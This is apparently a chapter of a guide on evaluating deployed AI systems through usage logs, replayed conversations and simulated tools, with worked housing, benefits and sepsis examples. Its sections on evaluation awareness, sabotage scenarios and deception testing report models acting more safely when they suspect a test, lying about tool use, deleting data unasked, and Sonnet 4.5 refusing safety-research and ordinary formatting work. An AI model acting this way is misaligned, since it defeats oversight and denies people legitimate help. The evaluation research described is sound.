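Claude nearly always finds an answer to the tool's questions. Anthropic gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running and prefers to sit down. If the question is what went wrong in each conversation, and "nothing" isn't an option, ordinary conversations will end up in groups that describe problems.

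The group descriptions can exaggerate further, because the tool's instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour. The tool may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Group sizes are also unstable, since two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using such groups to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends multiple-choice questions instead.

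Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But Anthropic found that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

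For example, suppose Claude is asked, "What mood does the user want?" The question is sensible for a request for a poem, but for a request to fix a spreadsheet, Claude would have to make up a mood, and nobody could open the conversation to find out that it had. Something similar seems to have affected Oxford's results. Anthropic removed one of its questions because staff strongly suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading descriptions.

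Anthropic also withheld descriptions of how people got around Claude's safeguards, though it shared most descriptions of what they were trying to do. It altered or removed the following shares of the open-ended results, and told the researchers why:

| Team | Groups | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford (without the removed question) | 3.33% | 3.85% |
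| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These shares are small, but anyone studying how people evade safeguards would lose the most relevant results.

Before publication, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from that software. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will protect people better but also hide more of the rare uses an assessor may be looking for.

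The contracts left the researchers free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and content that could help with misuse. But Anthropic chose the teams, all of which it already knew. It also ran every query and decided what to release. The studies are therefore more independent than a company's own report, but less so than research by someone who holds the data.

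### How OpenAI counts ChatGPT messages

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the newest large study of ChatGPT use, covers July 2024 to September 2026 and was updated on 26 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI now classifies 1,000,000 messages from each month, up from 300,000 in the previous version.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains the process for an earlier release. Software removes personal details and separates each message from its account. A language model then reads the message, with up to ten earlier ones for context, and chooses labels from fixed lists. The model gets separate prompts for the topic, for whether the message relates to work, and for whether the user is asking for information, wants something done or is expressing a feeling.

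| | Anthropic Insights pilot | ChatGPT data, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A whole conversation | One message |
| Sample | About 250,000 per study, from April and May 2026 | 1,000,000 a month for 27 months |
| Categories | Groups formed from the answers, and some multiple-choice questions | Fixed labels |
| Privacy | Minimum group sizes and a manual review of the results | Random noise, and no figures for groups of 100 or fewer |
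| More useful for | Finding uses nobody had listed | Following known uses over time |

The choice of unit can change the result a great deal. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled conversations and then took one message from each. The later releases sample messages directly, so long conversations count for more. Suppose caseworkers have 90 conversations of two messages each about housing rules and 10 of thirty messages each about letters. Letters then make up 10% of the conversations but

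$$\frac{10 \times 30}{10 \times 30 + 90 \times 2} = 62.5\%$$

of the messages. Both figures are correct. The first suits a question about how often people need a letter, and the second a question about what the system spends its time on.

Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that the work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% between July 2024 and September 2026, while the share about writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%. It lists practical advice as the largest category in September 2026, at 28.1%, and help with coding at 4.6%.

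Work use of ChatGPT can grow even while its share of all use falls. In the earlier study by Chatterji and colleagues, work messages rose from 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million in June 2025, but their share fell from 47% to 27% because other use grew faster. The data also leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where people may now do much of their work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that total requests per active business user grew 1.4-fold between April and November 2026.

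OpenAI's labels have the same weakness as the questions in the Claude pilot. OpenAI checked them against human judgement on WildChat conversations, and no researcher read the ChatGPT messages. This probably affects fixed labels such as "translation" less than open questions about a user's attitude, but nobody outside the company can tell how much less accurate the labels are on ChatGPT's own mix of uses.

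### Who is missing from the records

Neither dataset would include the housing assistant. The Claude pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, and the ChatGPT data cover only accounts that individuals manage. Assessors of a product built on an API therefore have to rely on that product's own records. If an office used the consumer figures to estimate its caseworkers' mix of uses, the estimate would be based on a different product that people use at home as well as at work.

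People can also keep their conversations out of the records. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, along with deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who gave their age as under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in. METR's sample contained only consumer users who had opted in to such sharing. People probably opt out or delete conversations more often when they discuss debt, illness or an employer's secrets. If so, the records underrepresent the uses that could do the most harm, and no analysis of the remaining conversations can show by how much.

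It is less obvious when an analysis leaves out people who gave up. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. The analysis compares later use with use in the first 28 days, so it has to exclude people who sent nothing in that period, because a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. But a reader could easily assume the 50% increase applies to everyone who signed up.

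Finally, many affected people never type anything into the system. A household that moves down the queue doesn't appear in the assistant's log, and neither does a child whose parent acts on a chatbot's advice. The office at least knows who applied, whereas most chatbot companies don't know whom their products affect. The office can compare the applications in the log with all applications by language, household size and route, and telephone a few people who started the form but never finished it. Complaints also help if the complaint form asks about decisions in general, so that people don't need to know that AI was involved.

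### Working with a small log

Unlike the AI companies, a housing office can have a few people read a useful share of its log. A two-week trial with all caseworkers might produce 1,800 sessions in which somebody typed a question or request.

**The office should set privacy limits before the trial starts.** It should write down why it is collecting the log, which fields it will keep, who may read them and when it will delete them. It should remove names and case numbers before anyone labels a session, and tell caseworkers and applicants what it records. It should also rule out using the log to rank individual caseworkers, or they will take awkward questions to the free chatbot on their phones. Much of this can go into the data protection impact assessment.

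The office also needs a minimum size for any group it reports. A minimum of 100, as in the ChatGPT data, would hide nearly everything in a sample of a few hundred, so the office might choose 10. Hiding a small group's count isn't always enough. In Anthropic's example, 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, so anyone can work out that the remaining one showed high frustration. The office can avoid this by merging the small category with another.

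The office can **draw a random sample of whole sessions** by numbering them and having a computer pick 300. Choosing the first 300 would mostly show people learning the tool, and choosing "interesting" ones would make odd uses look common. One-line sessions and sessions that ended in an error message have to stay in, since they may be the only sign that somebody gave up. If few sessions involve Somali applications, the office can label all of them and weight the results so that they count in proportion to their share of all sessions.

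Two caseworkers each read and label all 300 sessions without seeing the other's labels. The categories are the uses listed in the assessment boundary, plus "something else" and "can't tell", so that neither caseworker has to force a session into the wrong category.

**Checking agreement.** In a 2025 study of Claude conversations, Anthropic labelled part of WildChat by hand and revised its definitions until agreement between people and Claude passed 80%. For a rare use, a plain percentage overstates agreement because it counts the many sessions that nobody flagged. For example, the two caseworkers might find that colleagues unexpectedly ask the assistant whether an applicant is telling the truth. Both flag the same 8 sessions for this use, each flags 4 more that the other doesn't, and neither flags the remaining 284. They agree on 97.3% of all sessions, but on only half of the 16 that either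 of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.973 - 0.923}{1 - 0.923} \approx 0.65$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two people would reach if each applied the label to a random 4% of sessions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.65, the caseworkers should discuss the disputed sessions, tighten the definition and label a fresh batch. If the office later wants a model to label the other 1,500 sessions, it can test the model against these human labels.

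**Compare the results with the scope.** After discussion, the caseworkers settle on these figures:

| Use | Sessions out of 300 | In the assessment boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a file | 270 | Yes |
| Is the applicant telling the truth? | 12 | No |
| Draft a refusal letter | 6 | Yes |
| Can't tell | 12 | – |

The assessors should reopen the assessment because of the second row. The 12 sessions are 4% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%, so this probably happened between 40 and 125 times in two weeks. Nobody has tested whether the assistant can judge honesty, and a family could lose their home because of a wrong answer.

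The third row changes the office's earlier estimate that caseworkers would draft 300 letters a year with the assistant. Six of the 300 sessions suggest 36 letters in two weeks, or about 940 a year. With so few sessions the range is wide, from roughly 430 to 2,000, but even the lowest figure is above 300. If 10% of letters still state the wrong deadline and half of those households miss their appeal, the estimated number of households harmed each year rises from 15 to about 47, with a range of 22 to 100. This assumes that the two weeks were typical. If the office clears its backlog of refusals every January, the trial would overstate the number of letters. The office could check this against last year's monthly counts of refusals.

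## Replaying real conversations to predict behaviour

A log records how one version of the system behaved. Suppose that in May the supplier announces release 3.3 of the housing assistant. Before its caseworkers depend on the new release, the office wants to know how it handles their requests. The office can replay recorded conversations by keeping each one up to the caseworker's last message, deleting the old reply, and having the new release write another.

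OpenAI does this with ChatGPT and calls it deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), all from OpenAI, describe the method and test its forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

1. Sample. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
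2. Regenerate. The new model writes the next reply, in surroundings as close to the real product as the researchers can make them.
3. Audit. They run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Estimate. They add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that marks the replies, and count. The failure rate in the simulation is the forecast for real use.
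5. Check. After release, they mark real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the two rates.

Because the sample is random, the mix of uses comes from real users and assessors don't have to guess it. But the replay stops after one reply, so it can't show a user acting on a bad answer and then asking a worse question. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

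### How well the forecasts did

The study covers four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 checked the replies for 20 types of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or reinforcing a user's delusions, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

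The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from "challenging prompts", real conversations that OpenAI had selected because earlier models failed on them. The other assumed that each failure would be as common as it was with the previous model.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the team saw the real rates. The team registered a first set in March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered a new set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at those rates. The final forecasts came too late to inform the release.

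For harmful content, real failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7, a much smaller lead. Across all 20 types of failure, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

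It is harder to predict the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The results for GPT-5.4 varied a lot, as these five types of failure show:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
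|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21 and wrong about the direction of change.

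The results did not support the team's main hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 types but not on average (p = 0.66). The average is sensitive to individual types because the scoring gives common failures more weight. Excluding just one type, fabricated facts, would have put the simulation ahead on average.

An assumption of no change is hard to improve on when most rates hardly move, but it can never predict a rise. The simulation was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A decision-maker can't use that figure directly, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. They can see the forecast, which differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight types. Five of those rates then moved in the predicted direction.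 The other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) rose when the forecast was a fall. A forecast improvement is therefore weak grounds for removing a safeguard.

OpenAI has since changed the comparison. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed conversations with both the old model and the new one and compared the two simulated rates, so a fault in the simulation that affects both models equally cancels out. But OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. For that release, the method lost its main advantage over ordinary tests, which is that people can later check whether the forecast was right.

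### Changed inputs or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different requests, or because the test environment doesn't behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two with one extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own real conversations. Let $P$ be GPT-5.4's real failure rate, $F$ the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, and $S$ the rate in the extra simulation. Then

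$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{S}{P} \times \frac{F}{S}$$

In $S/P$, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the environment or chance. In $F/S$, only the conversations differ.

These errors can cancel out. If an unfaithful environment halves the rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck and may be badly wrong next time.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. In the GPT-5.6 card, the median environment error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for dishonesty and similar conduct.

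Changes in what people ask had a smaller effect, but the models compared were successive versions of one product. Failure rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed between releases. This suggests replaying the most recent conversations, although some of the drift may have come from OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions during those months.

The audit for unlisted failures has had only one real success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by auditing a simulation of that release. The old conversations contained no examples for the new model to copy, so replaying them can reveal a behaviour that only the new model has. But the failure was fairly common and was already known when they ran the audit.

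### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will understate how often it fails in real use.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. First, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. Second, they searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Third, they searched the reasoning for any mention of how someone might grade or monitor it.

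| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On the other two measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The traditional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the detector mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

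The detector measures a model's ability to spot a test when asked, while the other two rows measure its tendencies. A model with this ability may never think about whether it is being tested while it works, and even if it does, it may not act differently.

Some evidence suggests that models behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, and two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the caution, since the most obvious hazards may both look like tests and be easy to refuse. Suspicion can also encourage unsafe behaviour. In one episode, a model reasoned that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with a hazardous pour.

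### A realistic setting with an unrealistic task

Replay can't test situations that haven't happened yet, so assessors have to invent scenarios for those. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, used invented scenarios to test whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and also checked how convincing the scenarios were.

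The team used Petri, an open-source tool in which another model plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions. By default, that model tended to produce fake-looking results and suspiciously convenient tools. The team therefore intercepted the requests Claude Code sends and built a close imitation of its tools and instructions.

To check how realistic the imitation was, the researchers took their own staff's Claude Code sessions, summarised the task in each, and ran the same tasks in the imitation. They then showed models one real and one imitation session and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the imitation session contained a sabotage scenario, the models usually identified it as the test, often because the stakes were so high.

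Souly and colleagues distinguish between test awareness caused by the environment and test awareness caused by the task. Better tools and messages reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, but it weakens the evidence less if a real task of that sort would make the model equally suspicious.

Without being asked, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and 17.1% when it reasoned first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. These rates depend on which attempts assessors count. The model that ran the test could rewind and try a different approach whenever the tested model showed suspicion, so suspicion is less common in the final attempts than across all attempts. The institute calculated both rates, and an assessor who keeps rewriting a scenario until the model stops mentioning tests should do the same.

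The team found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated marker flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. The institute treats this as limited evidence, because a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. The result on refusals is easier to trust. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request from the team to format some text about those scenarios.

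### Simulating the tools

Chat replies are easy to replay, but agent sessions are harder because the agent may open files, send messages or delete data. The files have usually changed since the original session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. To address this, OpenAI has another model supply the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave the tool simulator four aids:

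- the original session, so that an identical action gets the identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They then showed a model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. The team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so the result applies to one carefully prepared setting. In OpenAI's later tests, a newer judge chose the simulated session about 42% of the time.

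OpenAI has since used the method to make one prediction that later monitoring supported. Its simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff began to use the model.

Replay has not always kept evaluation awareness low in later tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious unwanted actions, and Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes suspicion a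 less likely explanation for the improvement, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Scenarios written by outsiders have the same problem. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one of its higher reasoning settings. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

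### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside assessors can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could substitute for them. They had each of three models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

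These results are surprisingly good, given that the conversations are from 2023 and 2024 and were with much older models. They can be used to compare products roughly, but not to claim that one product fails 20% less often than another.

WildChat is much worse at predicting behaviour on work that involves tools. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six types of failure most relevant to agents. About two-thirds of the paper's sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

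Assessors outside a laboratory also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which helps show whether the model knew a statement was false. Hiding the reasoning from the marker raised the average error for dishonesty and similar conduct from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Anyone with a modest budget could repeat part of this study. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories through their APIs and used GPT-5.4 to check the responses for misaligned behaviour. Their ranking of 11 of these models was nearly identical to one that Anthropic researchers had produced using Petri. GPT-5.4 may grade other OpenAI models too leniently. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. An outside assessor should use grading models from at least two companies and check a sample of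 the grades by hand.

### What the forecasts leave out

The main ChatGPT results exclude business accounts, API traffic, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They therefore leave out systems such as the housing assistant, as the published usage data does.

The forecasts may also describe the model without the rest of the product. Before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI predicted that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 47 breaches in every 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that this figure excludes the effect of the product's other safeguards, so users should see fewer breaches.

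OpenAI says its experiments can detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages, so rarer harms need other methods. Red teams can look for these rarer failures directly, but their results won't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

Replaying old conversations can miss even common failures when a release adds a new kind of use. If release 3.3 can telephone applicants, the old log contains no requests for calls, so replaying it won't show how the assistant behaves on the telephone. The office would need to test that feature with invented scenarios and a small observed pilot.

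### What a deployer can copy

A deployer can replay its own log without OpenAI's resources. The bank Nubank tests new versions of its customer-service agents in simulation before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 100 simulated sessions take less than ten minutes. In these sessions, any tool that would read or change customer data is simulated and returns invented responses. The screening caught failed tool calls and a faulty server set-up. Most of the engineering work went into making the simulated tools match the real ones, and Nubank still relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

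The housing office could do something similar with 300 random requests from its log, provided the log's stated purpose allows this.

1. Restore each file as it stood on the day of the request, including the scanned letters. Give the assistant read-only copies, and block anything that would send a letter or change a record.
2. Replay the requests with release 3.2, the version that answered them originally. If it now fails much more or less often than it did in real use, repair the test environment before going further.
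3. Replay them with release 3.3.
4. Have two caseworkers mark both sets of replies without knowing which release wrote them.
5. Write down the expected failure rate for each use before the switch, and check it against a fresh sample from the log a month later.

Giving both releases the same requests makes a difference between them easier to detect in a small sample. Suppose that, out of 300 requests, both releases fail on the same 9, only the old one fails on 3 more, and only the new one fails on 12 others. The failure rate has risen from 4% to 7%. If the releases were equally reliable, the 15 requests on which they differ would split at least this unevenly only about 3.5% of the time, so the new release is probably worse. With a separate sample of 300 requests for each release, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 11% of the time, and the office could easily have dismissed it.

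An assessor with no log can still ask the provider for its forecasts from before the release, the real rates afterwards, the environment error, and a list of the traffic it left out. If the provider has only the forecasts, nobody has yet checked whether they came true.

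## Checking the assumptions that connect evidence to real use

Deployment simulation is realistic, but it still assumes that the test environment behaves like the real product. Every other finding in an assessment also depends on assumptions, and five of them come up nearly every time.

| Assumption | How it can fail | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | Real requests are shorter than the test questions, as in Warsaw, or leave out key facts, as the medical chatbot's users did | Sort a few hundred random real requests by kind and compare the shares with those in the test |
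| Same configuration | The supplier changes the model, or testers leave out the product's standing instructions | Send the same 50 requests through the real product every week and compare the answers |
| Working equipment | Scans come out crooked, or the connection drops | Follow 100 requests from start to finish where people work, and count those that get no answer |
| Attentive reviewers | Staff have less time than in the trial, or have come to trust the system | Plant known errors during a normal week and count how many staff catch |
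| Stable behaviour over time | Rules change, users pick up new habits, or the system drifts | Mark a random sample of real outputs every month and watch the failure rate |

Assessors easily overlook the equipment, because a request that never gets through produces no output to evaluate, and a folder of test files contains only files that someone was able to open.

### A benefits-advice chatbot

The assumption about inputs covers the mix of uses as well as the wording of each request. If a system fails at different rates on different kinds of request, its expected failure rate is

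$$F = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of all use that request kind $i$ makes up and $f_i$ is the failure rate for that kind.

In this invented example, a city's chatbot drafts answers to residents' questions about benefits, and a staff member checks each draft before sending it. The city expects 500,000 questions a year. The testers used mostly practical questions because those were easy to write, but residents turn out to ask much more about what they are entitled to.

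| Kind of question | Failure rate | Share in the test | Adds to test failures | Share in real use | Adds to real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical, such as opening hours | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Which documents to send | 4% | 15% | 0.6% | 35% | 1.4% |
| What a person is entitled to | 12% | 5% | 0.6% | 25% | 3.0% |
| **All questions** | | 100% | **2.0%** | 100% | **4.8%** |

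The failure rate more than doubles even though the chatbot is exactly as good at each kind of question as the testers found.

Now add the staff who check the drafts. The city assumed that they would catch 90% of errors, which would leave 0.2% of answers wrong, or 1,000 a year. If they catch only 60%, and the mix is the real one, then

$$4.8\% \times (1 - 0.60) = 1.92\%$$

of answers go out wrong, or 9,600 a year. With only the mix wrong, the figure would have been 2,400, and with only the catch rate wrong, 4,000. The two mistakes multiply, so a team that looks at each one alone will underestimate what they do together.

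The calculation also assumes that staff catch the same share of every kind of error. They may well spot a wrong opening time more easily than a wrong entitlement. Suppose they catch 90% of errors in practical answers, 70% in answers about documents and 50% in answers about entitlement. They would then catch 72% of all errors with the test's mix of questions and 59% with the real mix. The city should therefore plant errors in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

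### What catch rate to assume

Published figures for human review vary too much to borrow one safely. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which scientific reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition, a reduction of about 88%, which is close to what the city assumed. If the chatbot's reviewers matched the worst of these results, about 18,000 wrong answers a year would be sent, compared with about 2,900 if they matched the best.

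Some of the variation probably comes from how much checking people do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts against company accounts and could look up a limited number of lines. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. Each limit was tested on only 25 faulty drafts, and the experiment did not include human reviewers. Still, the results are a good reason to ask, before accepting that "a person checks every answer", how many minutes that person will have.

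The chatbot's 500,000 questions over 250 working days come to 2,000 a day. Ten reviewers would each have 200 drafts a day to check, with a little over two minutes for each. A trial in which each reviewer handled 40 a day would give them five times as long per draft, so the city could not expect the same catch rate in real use.

Before paying for a check, assessors can work out how much the answer could matter. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-benefit payments and varied the share of flagged errors that human reviewers correct. Raising that share from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that met the study's target from 17 to 21 when staff reviewed only what the AI flagged, and from 24 to 27 when ordinary review continued as well. In that simulation, a poor guess about reviewers changes the conclusion only moderately. For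 the chatbot, raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% would cut the number of wrong answers that go out by three-quarters, so the city should measure the catch rate first.

### When part of the use is untested

Suppose the city then finds that 10% of real questions are about appeals, which nobody tested. If the other 90% keep their relative proportions, they contribute $0.90 \times 4.8\% = 4.32\%$ to the overall failure rate. The appeals questions could add from 0 percentage points, if the chatbot never fails on them, to 10, if it always does. The failure rate before review therefore lies between 4.3% and 14.3%.

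Nobody expects the failure rate on appeals questions to be at either extreme, but using the average for the other questions would hide an unsupported assumption, since appeals may be harder than anything in the test. A small test of appeals questions would be much more useful. If the chatbot answered 100 varied ones without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate on them below about 3%, and the top of the range for its overall failure rate would fall from 14.3% to 4.6%.

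### A sepsis model that depended on doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use health-record software from Epic Systems, which sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis throughout their stay and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Epic released a successor in 2022 and no longer offers the first version, but the way that version failed is still instructive.

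In 2021, researchers in Michigan published an outside validation of the Epic Sepsis Model based on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay. It missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, which also reports that Epic disputed the study.

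Much of the gap arose because the two sides counted different things. Epic's developers had treated a case as sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and they dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. But a hospital buys such a model to find patients whom its doctors haven't noticed yet. This points to an assumption underlying the other five, that the test measures what people need from the system.

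Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing more closely, using 77,582 hospital stays. They calculated the area under the curve three times:

- 0.87 with every score up to the patient's discharge
- 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis
- 0.47 with only the scores from before doctors had also ordered any test or treatment that suggested they suspected it

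In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria. The model used data generated by doctors' own actions, so its best scores partly reflected what the doctors already suspected. Earlier scores are also based on less information, which may explain some of the drop. Epic replied that other organisations had used the model within different workflows and published good results for patients, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Both findings can be true, because a model with modest accuracy may still help a hospital that builds a good routine around its alerts.

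The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, as Malcom explains in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Those hospitals arguably had the most to gain from the model.

For the new version, Epic adopted the international definition of sepsis and let each hospital tune the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new model on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients.

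That is a real improvement, but results from one hospital still don't fully apply to another. The hospital in Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If the Michigan hospital had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of the cases in the study.

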